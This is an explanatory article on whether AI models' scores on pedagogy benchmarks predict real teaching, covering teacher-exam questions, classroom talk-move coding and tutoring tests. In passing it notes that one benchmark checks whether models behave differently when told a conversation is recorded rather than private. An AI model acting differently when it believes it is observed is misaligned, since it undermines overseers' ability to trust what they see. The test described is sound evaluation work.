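# Do education benchmark rankings predict how well AI models perform in real teaching?

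## What do pedagogy benchmarks measure, and what are their scores taken to show?

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. Education benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Teachers use these models to plan lessons and mark work, and students use them as tutors. Some education benchmarks consist of questions on school subjects. Pedagogy benchmarks consist of questions about teaching itself, often from the examinations that teachers sit, and the strongest models answer 80 to 90 percent of them correctly. Anyone choosing a model for a school or a teaching product has dozens to pick from, and a ranking by exam score is an obvious guide. Separate evidence is needed to show whether that ranking holds when a model has to interpret a real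 lesson or help a particular student.

### An exam question and a tutoring session

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Pedagogy Benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions from Chilean teacher examinations. In one preschool science question, the test-taker must choose which of four children has met the curriculum objective of communicating simple properties, such as texture or size, of the natural things they explore. One child draws stones, one notices his reflection in a spoon, one gathers leaves in a basket, and a girl called Soledad rubs seeds in her hands and says "Prickly". The correct answer is Soledad, because only she puts a property of a natural thing into words.

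When a student asks for help with a mathematics problem, a human tutor could start explaining or could first ask a question such as "what do you know about what the problem is asking?", which Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview* gives as typical of good tutors. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) collected 520 key moments from transcripts of real sessions where experienced teachers judged that the tutor faced a choice between scaffolding and a push for rigor. Scaffolding is temporary support that puts the problem within the student's reach, while a push for rigor means asking a student to think harder when they are ready. Several teachers labelled each moment, and the majority label became the right answer.

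The Soledad question gives all the information needed to answer it. An examiner has already chosen the problem, left out whatever else happened that morning, and listed the correct response with three wrong ones. A tutor without this help must notice that a decision is due, judge from the student's remarks so far whether the student is lost or merely hesitant, and compose a reply. The same hint could help one student but take away another's chance to think for herself. Even teachers who read the transcript at leisure may disagree about what the moment called for, hence the majority vote. A task like this, whose right answer depends on a particular lesson, student and moment, is a situated task. It becomes an interactive task when the model's response also changes what the student does next.

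The psychologist Lee Shulman gave education research its usual vocabulary for what teachers know. Subject knowledge includes knowing that a third is larger than a quarter, and why. Pedagogical knowledge is general knowledge of teaching and learning, such as knowing that a student's explanation usually reveals more than a bare answer. Pedagogical content knowledge combines the two. It includes knowing that many children think a quarter is larger than a third because four is larger than three, and knowing which drawing would challenge that belief. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models intended for use in education, describes pedagogical content knowledge as the capacity to turn subject matter into something teachable.

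Besides knowing things, a model may have to interpret teaching, for example by reading a transcript and recognising where the teacher pressed a student for reasons. It may also have to tutor, which means making such moves itself and adjusting them as the student responds. Only what students can do afterwards shows whether they learned from the tutoring. *ELBench* tests some of these separately. In one module, models teach a simulated student (a language model playing a learner) over several turns, and in another they choose the better response to a classroom situation. The Chilean questions test knowledge. Some require only recall, such as an item on Bowlby's theory of attachment, while others, like Soledad's, describe short scenes that call for a little judgement.

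### How the Pedagogy Benchmark works

Chile's education ministry sets the source examination, the ECEP, for teachers in publicly funded schools. Each paper has 60 multiple-choice questions on subject and pedagogical knowledge. The results count towards promotion, and early-career teachers who fail repeatedly can lose seniority or even their jobs, so the ministry had good reason to write the questions carefully. Even so, promotion also depends on a portfolio of the teacher's work.

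Lelièvre and colleagues, of the company Fab Inc and its AI-for-Education initiative, extracted 9,978 questions from 192 exam papers set between 2017 and 2023. They translated the questions from Spanish with a small OpenAI model and removed near-duplicates, which were common because the ministry reuses questions. A specialist in pedagogy then discarded questions that were unclear, tested only subject content, or presupposed Chilean law or culture. The team ran the remaining questions through 36 models. For about a tenth of the questions, 31 of the 36 models answered incorrectly. The team inspected these questions, found grammatical slips, ambiguities and multiple defensible answers, and dropped those items too. This check was sensible, but it probably raises scores a little because it misses flawed questions that most models happen to answer "correctly".

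The finished set has 1,143 questions. The main part, on cross-domain pedagogical knowledge (CDPK), has 920, and a separate test on special educational needs has 223. The CDPK questions run from preschool to secondary level and cover teaching strategies, assessment, student understanding, theories of education and classroom management.

Each prompt gives the model three solved examples from the same subject area, followed by the question, and the model must reply with a single letter. Its score is the percentage of replies that match the official key. A CDPK score is based on 899 questions, because another 21 serve as the solved examples. Lelièvre and colleagues repeated the test 20 times with eight models, and the standard deviation of a model's score never exceeded 0.43 percentage points. They also varied the position of the correct answer and found that some models choose option D too rarely,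 although this hardly affected the overall scores. Guessing would give a score of 25 percent, and accuracy across 97 models ranged from 28 to 89 percent.

The paper also estimates that a trainee teacher would score about 50 percent. This makes the models look good by comparison, but Lelièvre and colleagues urge caution about the figure. They had results from more than 25,000 teachers, but only as averages for whole exam papers, so they assigned each question the average mark of the paper it came from. That average combines easy questions with hard ones, and questions about the subject with questions about teaching it. Chilean teachers sit papers only in the subjects they teach, so no individual has ever taken the whole CDPK, and nobody knows how a group of good teachers would do on its 899 questions. The results cover 2017 to 2021, while the questions run to 2023. Four methods of estimation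 all gave roughly 50 percent, but they all start from the same kind of aggregate, so their agreement provides limited support for the estimate. The term "trainee" is also imprecise, because the ECEP is an exam for teachers already in post.

### Validity, agreement and rank

Two concepts from educational measurement help in judging what a score shows. Construct validity is how far a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. A spelling test dictated in a noisy room has lower construct validity because the marks partly reflect hearing. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later or separate outcome that matters. An exam has some predictive validity if trainees who do well on it in June turn out to teach better in December.

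The main concern about the CDPK's construct validity is that it may measure general exam ability more than knowledge of teaching. Model scores on its general and special-needs parts correlate at 0.94, and Lelièvre and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how closely either part tracks general knowledge tests. Evidence from outside education makes the concern reasonable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks that claim to measure different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models about as similarly as benchmarks that claim to measure the same one. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. The study did not include teaching as a capability category,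 so it bears on the CDPK only by analogy.

Comparisons of this kind rest on rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. Suppose five models finish an exam in the order A, B, C, D, E and a tutoring test in the order B, A, C, E, D. The usual formula, Spearman's, adds the squares of each model's change in rank, here 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. The correlation is then 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24), or 0.8, which is high even though the top model on the exam comes second on the tutoring test. If A instead falls from first to last while the others keep their order, the correlation drops to 0. When the models range from very weak to very strong, the correlation can be high even if the order among the top few is close to random.

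Studies of classroom transcripts use other measures. Cohen's kappa gives the agreement between two raters, corrected for what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Suppose two people read the same 100 teacher utterances and each mark ten as pressing a student for reasoning. They agree on 88 utterances, four marked by both and 84 by neither. Two raters who each marked ten at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is only (88 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.33, despite the high raw agreement.

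Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the rater or model flags. If a teacher presses students for reasoning in 20 utterances, and a model flags 25 utterances, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 60 percent and its recall is 75 percent. A model can get high recall by flagging nearly everything, so neither figure means much without the other.

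### Does the test still separate the best models?

Exam designers describe a question by its difficulty, the share of test-takers who get it right, and its discrimination, how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to language models. A question that every model answers correctly has no discrimination, and a benchmark is saturated once most of its questions are like this.

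In mid-2025, the top two models on the CDPK differed by less than one percentage point, or eight questions out of 899. The sampling margin around a score near 88 percent is about two points either way, and Lelièvre and colleagues warned readers not to rely on the exact order. By January 2026, the leading models had similar scores. In *OpenLearnLM Benchmark*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven frontier models on pedagogy questions, and six scored between 84.6 and 89.6 percent. The result is directly relevant to the Chilean test because 1,143 of the 1,386 pedagogy questions in their collection come from the Pedagogy Benchmark. They scored the models on a held-out portion that probably contained fewer than 300 pedagogy questions, so the margin is nearer four points either way.

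Desai and colleagues treat a benchmark as saturated when the gap between the best and the median model falls below 0.05 on a normalised scale. The gap is 3.5 points out of 100 among the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested, but it was about 14 among the wider field of 2025, which included small models. So the test still separates weak models from strong ones, but it no longer ranks the strongest well enough for a buyer to rely on the order. Its public leaderboard was still in use during 2026. *Application-Driven Pedagogical Knowledge Optimization of Open-Source LLMs* (2026) used it as a yardstick in the spring, and by November the test's makers were also running leaderboards for newer tests, including *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers the foundations of early reading.

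The best score rose only from 88.8 percent in mid-2025 to 89.6 percent in January 2026, on slightly different mixes of questions, although the models had improved a good deal. Some of the questions that the best models still get wrong may have disputable answers. One special-needs question is about Rodrigo, a restless preschooler who leaves his seat, hides his classmates' supplies and seldom finishes a task. The model must choose which area support should focus on. The official answer is "cognitive", but a sensible teacher could argue for "social" or "emotional".

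Some of the remainder may also reflect real difficulty with pedagogy. In *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026), a study of a newer certification-style test, experts traced the causes of 150 wrong answers from each model they examined. Pedagogical errors, such as misjudging what a learner needs, made up 17.3 percent of a small model's mistakes and 52.0 percent of a frontier model's. Larger models make fewer mistakes overall, so the higher share does not mean that they understand learners worse. As models grow, failures of recall and perception mostly disappear, and pedagogical errors make up more of the mistakes that remain.

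A fixed public test can also become contaminated, meaning that its questions or close relatives of them get into a model's training data. Lelièvre and colleagues had good reason to think their first results were uncontaminated, since nobody had published the set before and the original papers were in Spanish, with the answers in separate files. Now the whole set is on the internet, and they can only ask users not to repost the questions. Developers can also overfit a test without training on its questions, by keeping whatever changes raise the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) compares this to repeatedly reusing the same validation data. It cites GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, where models did markedly worse on newly written questions of the same type. *Application-Driven Pedagogical Knowledge Optimization of Open-Source LLMs* illustrates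 the risk in education, because it reports tuning open models for pedagogical knowledge and measuring the outcome only on the CDPK. Nothing suggests that the models were trained on the questions, but a gain on the one test that guided the work is weaker evidence of better teaching knowledge than the same gain on a test not used during development.

### Adding skills and attitudes

Lee and colleagues built OpenLearnLM to test knowledge, skills and attitude, on the view that an educational model needs all three. The knowledge part has 2,304 multiple-choice questions. The skills part has more than 122,000 items across 46 scenarios in teaching, learning support, assessment, counselling, research and administration. In a typical item, the model receives data on a group of learners and must write an assessment of their level. Another language model marks each long answer out of ten against a rubric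 for that kind of task. The attitude part has 14 scenarios. Twelve test behaviour such as admitting uncertainty and guiding a learner instead of giving the answer. The other two test whether the model behaves differently when the prompt describes the conversation as recorded rather than private.

This test is broader, though not necessarily closer to classrooms. A language model, GPT-5 mini, wrote the skills items, and a model-run quality check passed 99.9 percent of them, which suggests the check was lenient. Lee and colleagues report weak or negative correlations among knowledge, skills and attitude, and conclude that each needs its own measurement. They may be right, but seven models are very few for a correlation, and knowledge was scored with an answer key while skills were scored by a model judge. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with model judges tend to produce similar rankings,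 whatever they set out to measure. Part of the apparent gap between knowledge and skills could therefore come from the difference in scoring.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Weaknesses of this sort are also common outside education. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language-model screen cut them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and coded how each one defined its target, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. A second review of 46 articles checked the coding for consistency. Chance-corrected agreement, measured with a relative of Cohen's kappa, was 0.524, which is moderate, so the percentages should be treated as approximate.

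Most of the articles (78.2 percent) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the benchmarks, 38.2 percent drew on human exams or other existing sources, and 81.3 percent scored at least some answers by exact match with a key. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. About half (53.4 percent) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2 percent compared their results with a more realistic setting.

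Bean and colleagues draw eight recommendations from these findings. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon they want to measure and exclude unrelated demands, such as awkward answer formats. They should sample tasks that represent the whole domain, acknowledge the limits of reused material, and prepare for contamination, for example by withholding some questions. They should also compare models statistically, analyse errors, and explain why the test is a valid measure of something that matters in practice.

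The Pedagogy Benchmark came out too late for the review, but it does better against this list than most of the articles reviewed. It states what it covers and leaves out, reports confidence intervals, and checks whether answer position affects results. Its sampling is weaker because its makers used the only suitable, openly licensed set of exams they could find, which came from a single country. It also includes no comparison with a more realistic setting.

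### From exam rank to classroom use

That last omission matters because of how people are likely to use the leaderboard. Lelièvre and colleagues offer it as a practical guide for companies choosing a model, and expect the results to help identify models suited to lesson-planning assistants, assessment tools and professional learning. A company that follows this advice assumes that a model that ranks high on the exam will do well in the company's own use. That holds only if the gap between two scores is more than noise and the scores reflect knowledge of teaching rather than general skill with multiple-choice questions. The model must also apply in conversation what it can pick out of a list, for a student it knows only through a few typed lines. If the use is tutoring, the student must learn more as a result. Statistical analysis of the exam scores can account for noise, but the exam data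 provide no evidence about what happens in the conversation or what the student learns.

*Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) objects that the benchmark shows only whether models can pass teacher-training exams. DrivenData's *Launching the K-12 AI Infrastructure Platform* similarly says that standardised tests in general do not measure how effective a model is as a tool for students or teachers. The benchmark's makers largely agree. They write that their questions can assess whether a model can pick the best strategy from a list, but not how well it supports a learner turn by turn.

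Such exams nevertheless have advantages, starting with how easy they are to run. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, Google's LearnLM Team (2025) compared leading models in live conversation, using 189 educators to play out learning situations and 206 experts to judge the results. That is impractical to repeat for every new release. Anyone with access to a model can run 899 questions with one-letter answers, and will get nearly the same score on a second run. The exam also covers the cheap and small models that matter most where money or connectivity is short, and it distinguishes well between them, which is useful to a ministry planning for offline tablets. Among models costing ten US cents per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), the best CDPK score rose from 50 percent in April 2024 to 82 percent in June 2025.

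The exam also tests knowledge that teaching requires. A tutor who cannot recognise evidence that a child has met an objective will struggle to decide what to do next. Lelièvre and colleagues cite evidence that human teachers' pedagogical knowledge correlates with many practical measures of teaching quality. They also argue that a model that behaves in pedagogically sound ways should be able to answer questions about that behaviour. If they are right, a poor score is a reason to doubt that a model teaches well, because a model that did would have passed. A high score is much weaker evidence of good teaching, because a model could have the knowledge without putting it into practice. Lelièvre and colleagues did not test the connection between scores and behaviour, but hoped that others would compare their scores with direct measures of how models behave.

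## How well do top-scoring models interpret real classroom talk?

Recognising good teaching should be easier than doing it, and it is easier to test because experts have already labelled transcripts of real lessons. Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, gave such transcripts to six models from the top of the Pedagogy Benchmark leaderboard. These models had scored 82 to 91 percent on the CDPK. Their agreement with the experts about what the teachers were doing ranged from 0.38 to 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, while two trained human coders had agreed with each other at above 0.90.

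### Six talk moves

The transcripts come from a collection of 567 school mathematics lessons that Suresh, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) released with *The TalkMoves Dataset*. The lessons come from public video archives and the team's own recordings. Most are American, and middle schools are over-represented. Human coders labelled every sentence a teacher spoke as one of six "talk moves", which are recognised kinds of teacher utterance, or as "none". The talk moves derive from accountable talk, a theory that holds that students learn from discussions where they explain their thinking and respond to each other's.

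Suppose a class is comparing two thirds with three quarters, and a student called Amir says "Three quarters is bigger." If the teacher repeats his exact words, she is restating. If she says "So Amir thinks three quarters is the greater fraction", she is revoicing, which means repeating an idea with something added or reworded. If she asks "Did everyone hear Amir?", she is keeping everyone together, a move that holds the class's attention and gets students to listen to each other. If she asks "Lena, what do you make of Amir's answer?", she is getting students to relate to another's idea. She presses for accuracy when she asks for a mathematical contribution or the right term, as in "What could we use as a common denominator?" She presses for reasoning when she asks for an explanation, evidence or a connection between ideas, as in "Why does that make three quarters bigger?" Plain praise, such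 as "Well done, Amir", is not one of these moves.

The two coders were members of the research team, which had written the coding manual with outside experts. They checked their agreement at the start and again about halfway through, and kappa for each move was between 0.91 and 1.0. For the move "keeping everyone together", Suresh and colleagues report raw agreement of 88 percent and kappas of 0.91 and 0.96. Kappa can never exceed raw agreement on the same data, so they must have calculated the percentage and the kappas on different bases.

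Other people using the same manual have agreed less closely. Luca Focsan, Abijuru Kamikazi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the TalkMoves Codebook Generalize to One-on-One Tutoring and Multimodal Interaction?*, gave it to two annotators, each with more than 20 years of teaching experience. After practice and an hour spent reconciling their interpretations, the two averaged a kappa of 0.74 on six tutoring sessions. That is not a fair human score for whole-class lessons either, because two of the classroom moves never came up in tutoring and some of the kappas are based on a handful of cases. But it suggests that a kappa above 0.90 requires close joint training as well as expertise.

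### How the models did

Vanacore and Kizilcec worked with 63 of the transcripts. They picked 800 utterances in which the six moves were about as common as in the full dataset, added up to 20 turns before each and one after, and merged overlapping stretches. This gave 13,239 utterances, including 10,522 teacher utterances with an expert label. Each model labelled all the teacher utterances under four prompts. Every prompt defined the six moves and asked the model to give each teacher utterance one label or leave it blank. The first prompt gave no examples, the second gave one example of each move, and the third gave three. The fourth included all the examples in the human coders' manual, which has from three for restating to eighteen for keeping everyone together.

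When the prompt gave only definitions, the models' kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.48. With the fullest prompt, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.58, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest. Its kappa corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 77 percent, only about 10 points more than the 67 percent a program would score by answering "none" every time.

For each move, the table shows the best configuration's results and the range across all six models under the same prompt. The frequencies come from Suresh and colleagues, and the rest comes from Vanacore and Kizilcec.

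| Talk move | Share of teacher utterances | Precision (Claude 4.5 Opus) | Recall (Claude 4.5 Opus) | Kappa (Claude 4.5 Opus) | Kappa, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating | 1.5% | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.57–0.72 |
| Relating to another's idea | 1.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52–0.68 |
| Pressing for accuracy | 13.2% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.58–0.66 |
| Keeping everyone together | 13.1% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.31–0.47 |
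| Pressing for reasoning | 1.2% | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Revoicing | 2.3% | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.28–0.39 |

The models are fairly good at identifying the first three moves and poor at the rest. They miss nearly half the cases of keeping everyone together. They find almost all cases of pressing for reasoning but also report a great many that the experts did not see. They miss about two in five real cases of revoicing, and most of the cases they flag are wrong.

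Vanacore and Kizilcec suggest that models are better at identifying moves that are evident in the wording than those that depend on classroom social dynamics. Restating and revoicing fit this explanation well, since recognising a verbatim repeat takes less judgement than deciding whether a paraphrase has developed an idea. Getting students to relate to another's idea doesn't fit, because it is among the most social moves, yet models identify it fairly consistently. The paper's discussion lists it as hard for models, but its tables show a kappa of at least 0.51 in all 24 combinations of model and prompt.

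Another likely cause is that some of the manual's distinctions are very fine. Under the manual, "How did you solve it?" counts as pressing for accuracy, "How did you know?" as pressing for reasoning, and "Why did your classmates think that it was 7/2?" as relating to another's idea. A model that labeled nearly every "how" or "why" question as pressing for reasoning would find almost all the real cases but also mislabel many other questions. This matches the results in all 24 combinations, where recall for this move never fell below 0.90 and precision never rose above 0.27. The explanation is a conjecture, because the summary tables don't show which utterances were misclassified, but a thoughtful teacher who had never seen the manual might well make the same mistakes.

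### What false alarms do to feedback

With a recall of 0.98, Claude 4.5 Opus finds 98 of every 100 real presses for reasoning. But its precision is 0.24, so only 24 percent of the utterances it flags are real presses. In finding those 98, it flags about 408 utterances, of which about 310 are false alarms.

Much of this is because presses are rare. They make up 1.17 percent of teacher utterances, so 100 real presses are spread over roughly 8,500 utterances. A model that wrongly flags 310 of the other 8,400 has an error rate under 4 percent on those utterances. Even that small error rate produces more false alarms than hits, because there are more than 80 other utterances for every real press.

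*Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse* (Suresh, Jacobs and colleagues, 2021) describes the TalkMoves application, which 21 teachers tried during the 2019–2020 school year. A teacher records a lesson, software transcribes it and labels the talk moves, and a dashboard shows how often she used each one. The application uses a classifier trained for this job, but it could instead rely on Claude 4.5 Opus with the fullest prompt.

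*EduBehaviors* (Bernado, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 298 teacher utterances per lesson in the dataset, so a typical lesson contains three or four presses for reasoning. The dashboard would report about 14. A teacher who rarely asks for reasons would therefore appear to do so often, and would have little cause to change. If she doubled her real presses to seven and the false alarms stayed constant, the dashboard's count would rise only from 14 to about 18. The dashboard would also inflate revoicing, reporting around 18 cases when there were really seven.

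The count for "keeping everyone together" would be almost exactly right, at about 40 reported for 39 real, but only because the misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. That is accurate enough for a bar chart, but not useful to a teacher who wants to replay the moments and learn from them, because nearly half the clips would show something else.

High recall is more useful when a person checks the results. A researcher looking for presses for reasoning could read 408 flagged utterances instead of all 8,500 and miss only 2% of the presses. This could save days of coding, though the same output would mislead a teacher who didn't check it.

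### The effect of examples

Adding examples to the prompt helped some models much more than others. Between the least detailed and most detailed prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 0.38 to 0.57, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 0.40 to 0.52, and Claude 4.5 Opus's from 0.48 to 0.58. Gemini 3 Pro gained less, rising from 0.48 to 0.54, and GPT-5 rose only from 0.47 to 0.49. o3, an older OpenAI model, scored about the same with both prompts.

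Most of the improvement came in "keeping everyone together", which the prompt defines as getting students to listen actively and orienting them to each other. The manual's examples include "Shelly?", "Go ahead." and "Are you finished?", which would be hard to guess from that definition. The six models found between 8 and 25 percent of the real cases without examples, and between 53 and 60 percent with all the examples. So the models did poorly with definitions alone partly because they didn't know the coders' conventions, and that part of the result is little evidence of whether they can follow a lesson.

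Adding more examples also led GPT-5 to apply the label "keeping everyone together" too often. Its precision on that move fell from 0.45 with three examples to 0.35 with all of them. Because the move is so common, the extra errors lowered GPT-5's overall kappa from 0.51 to 0.49.

No model improved much at identifying revoicing, and Claude 4.5 Opus got worse: its kappa fell from 0.38 with three examples to 0.31 with the full set. A difference between the printed prompts may explain this. In the shorter prompt, each example of revoicing includes the student's words, so "The answer is seven" follows a student who said the same thing in Spanish. The longer prompt omits the student's words, and without them nothing shows that the teacher is rewording anyone. Human coders could see the student's line, so for revoicing the longer prompt matched their instructions less closely than Vanacore and Kizilcec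 intended.

### Earlier attempts and newer pipelines

Researchers were automating this kind of coding before chatbots existed, by training smaller language models on sentences that experts had labelled. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Suresh and colleagues reported a classifier with an F1 of 79.3 percent in 2021, up from 65 percent for their 2019 system. A year later, a classifier trained on the publicly released lessons reached 76.3 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus, a far larger and more capable model, scored 61 percent when prompted to do the task. The test sets differ, but the gap is wide enough to show that training on a few hundred labelled lessons helps considerably.

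Prompted chatbots did poorly at first. Wang and Demszky (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate classroom transcripts on an established observation instrument without giving it examples. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the results as "quite poor" in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality*. Their own trained models matched human raters on qualities that depend on wording, such as the richness of mathematical language, but did worse on those that require more inference, such as whether the mathematics was clear. According to Vanacore and Kizilcec's summary, Long and colleagues (2024) found that models agreed moderately with experts but remained weak on subtler moves, and that adding examples sometimes worsened the results. A kappa of 0.58 is real progress over these earlier results.

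By September 2026, Bernado and colleagues had reported a much higher figure for the same dataset. They wrote 103 simple statements, such as that the utterance asks students for their reasoning, and had five models judge each one true or false for every teacher utterance in 50 lessons, rather than name the talk move directly. They then used the experts' labels to train a statistical classifier to predict the talk move from these judgements and the presence of 100 common words. On lessons left out of its training, the classifier reached a kappa of 0.756 with judgements from Claude Opus 5. Its F1 for pressing for reasoning was 0.75, compared with 0.42 for the best prompted model in 2025.

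Bernado and colleagues quote the 2025 study's figure of 0.58 as their baseline, but they used newer models, gave them whole lessons instead of short stretches, and trained the final step on expert labels. The labels probably account for a good part of the gain. Even with judgements from the weakest of the five models, the open-weights GPT-OSS 120B, kappa was 0.648. A classifier that used only counts of the 100 words, with no judgements from a language model, had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.66 on pressing for reasoning. The word "why" did most to separate that move from pressing for accuracy. The classifier beat every frontier model prompted in the 2025 study on this move because it had learned from the expert labels where the boundary lay and how rarely the move occurs.

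Some moves remain hard to identify. Revoicing was still the weakest, with an F1 of 0.63. On relating to another's idea, the new pipeline scored 0.66, slightly below the 0.69 that Claude 4.5 Opus had reached from a prompt. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since judging all 103 statements for one lesson cost $3.87 with Claude Opus 5 and 16 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, whose kappa was 0.722.

Checking a model's labels also helps. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models label 1,881 utterances from online mathematics tutoring and then review either their own labels or another model's. Reviewing raised kappa by 58 percent overall. For the reference labels, a human coder and Gemini had disagreed on 501 utterances, and a reviewer who did not know which label was whose sided with Gemini in 53 percent of them. A model that disagrees with one person therefore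 isn't always wrong. But the reference labels also include some of Gemini's own, which may inflate the models' scores.

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* by Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), a follow-up on the TalkMoves data, asked four models to give a short reason for each move they reported. A simple classifier given only the reasons told right labels from wrong ones with an F1 of 0.83. Reasons for wrong labels contained far more words like "might" and "could". A product could use the reasons to withhold doubtful labels from a teacher.

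In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), two chemistry specialists labelled 166 utterances from sessions with AI tutors, and the researchers refined a model's prompt against those labels. The model's labels for tutor moves then matched the specialists' with a kappa of 0.79. The researchers measured this on the same 166 utterances, so agreement would probably be lower on new sessions.

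### Do exam scores overstate readiness?

Vanacore and Kizilcec conclude that benchmark scores alone may substantially overestimate how ready a model is for work that depends on classroom talk. Their evidence supports this for products that prompt a general model and show its labels directly to teachers. Six models that do very well on the teachers' exam would all have given misleading counts of the most intellectually demanding move on the list, and a buyer could not have known this from the leaderboard.

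The size of the gap is harder to judge. An exam score near 90 percent and a kappa of 0.58 are on different scales, so the difference between them is not meaningful in itself. The human figure of above 0.90 comes from two people who had trained together on a manual their own team wrote. A better comparison would be with teachers who had passed the Chilean exam and then labelled the same transcripts from the same prompts, but Vanacore and Kizilcec had no such group. If such teachers also scored around 0.6, the models' scores would reflect the coding scheme more than any shortcoming in the models.

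The study also covers only one scheme in one subject. Talk moves suit whole-class mathematics discussion, and a model might do better or worse at recognising good feedback on an essay, for example. The transcripts and expert labels have been public since 2022, so some models may have been trained on them, in which case their scores on new lessons would be even lower. All six models came from the top of the leaderboard, so the study doesn't compare them with models that do poorly on exams.

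In the later work, much of the shortfall disappears when a system learns from expert labels, so a low score from prompting alone doesn't rule a model out for a developer willing to collect those labels. But the developer then needs to test the finished system, because the underlying model's exam score describes only one component of it.

Labelling a transcript uses real classroom talk, but the model doesn't interact with students because the lesson is already over. A model that confuses revoicing with restating could still reword a student's idea helpfully in conversation, as many good teachers do without knowing either term. Another could label every move correctly but give away the answer when teaching a student.

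## How do models perform when they have to tutor?

To test tutoring itself, researchers show a model a conversation in which a student has just made a mistake and have it write the tutor's next reply. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a student says that 5 times 6 is 50, and the tutor replies that 5 times 10 is 50 and invites another try. Many other replies would also work, so researchers can't grade this one with an answer key. Some benchmark makers train a reward model, a small network that gives better replies higher scores. Others write a rubric for a model judge to apply, or test a simulated student before and after the conversation. All these methods produce errors, so a model's score depends on the scoring method as well as the tutoring.

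### Solving problems and teaching them

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to score AI models' tutoring replies against those of human teachers. The conversations come from two collections, one of real online sessions with novice tutors and one of human teachers working with simulated students. The model under test continues each conversation, and its win rate is the share of conversations in which its reply scores higher than the human teacher's.

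To train the reward model, Macina and colleagues paired replies to the same conversation and preferred the one with more desirable features, such as a guiding question. Replies that contained part of the solution counted as worse. If r is the score the reward model gives a reply, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and m is an optional margin. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score pulls ahead of the other's. On 482 new examples, the trained model scored an expert's reply above a novice's 84 percent of the time. General chatbots prompted to judge the same pairs managed less than 70 percent.

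Some of the best problem solvers did badly as tutors. Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematical reasoning, solved 88 percent of a set of school word problems but had a tutoring win rate of 6 percent. GPT-4o solved 90 percent and had a win rate of 50 percent, while a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters solved 60 percent and had a win rate of 64 percent. Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between subject expertise and pedagogy. Their best evidence is SocraticLM, a version of Qwen2.5-Math retrained for tutoring. Retraining raised the win rate from 6 to 39 percent but cut problem solving from 88 to 73 percent.

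Across all eight models, however, the rank correlation between solving and win rate is about 0.2, which is closer to no relationship than to a trade-off. The best solver, Google's LearnLM 1.5 Pro, also tied for the highest win rate. It was the only model whose win rate held up well in longer conversations, at 66 percent, while the small Llama's fell from 64 to 45 percent.

It is also odd that a model that gets four in ten school problems wrong beats human teachers most of the time. The reward model probably responds more to the style of a reply than to its mathematics. Another of the benchmark's tasks shows why this matters in practice. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91 percent of problems on its own, but only 19 percent when the conversation already contained a student's wrong answer. A model that has accepted the student's error can still ask a well-phrased question about it, and the reward model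 may score that question highly.

These results are also old. The project's leaderboard, Macina and colleagues' *A Benchmark for Measuring Open-ended Pedagogical Capabilities of LLM Tutors* (2025), still lists only the original eight models.

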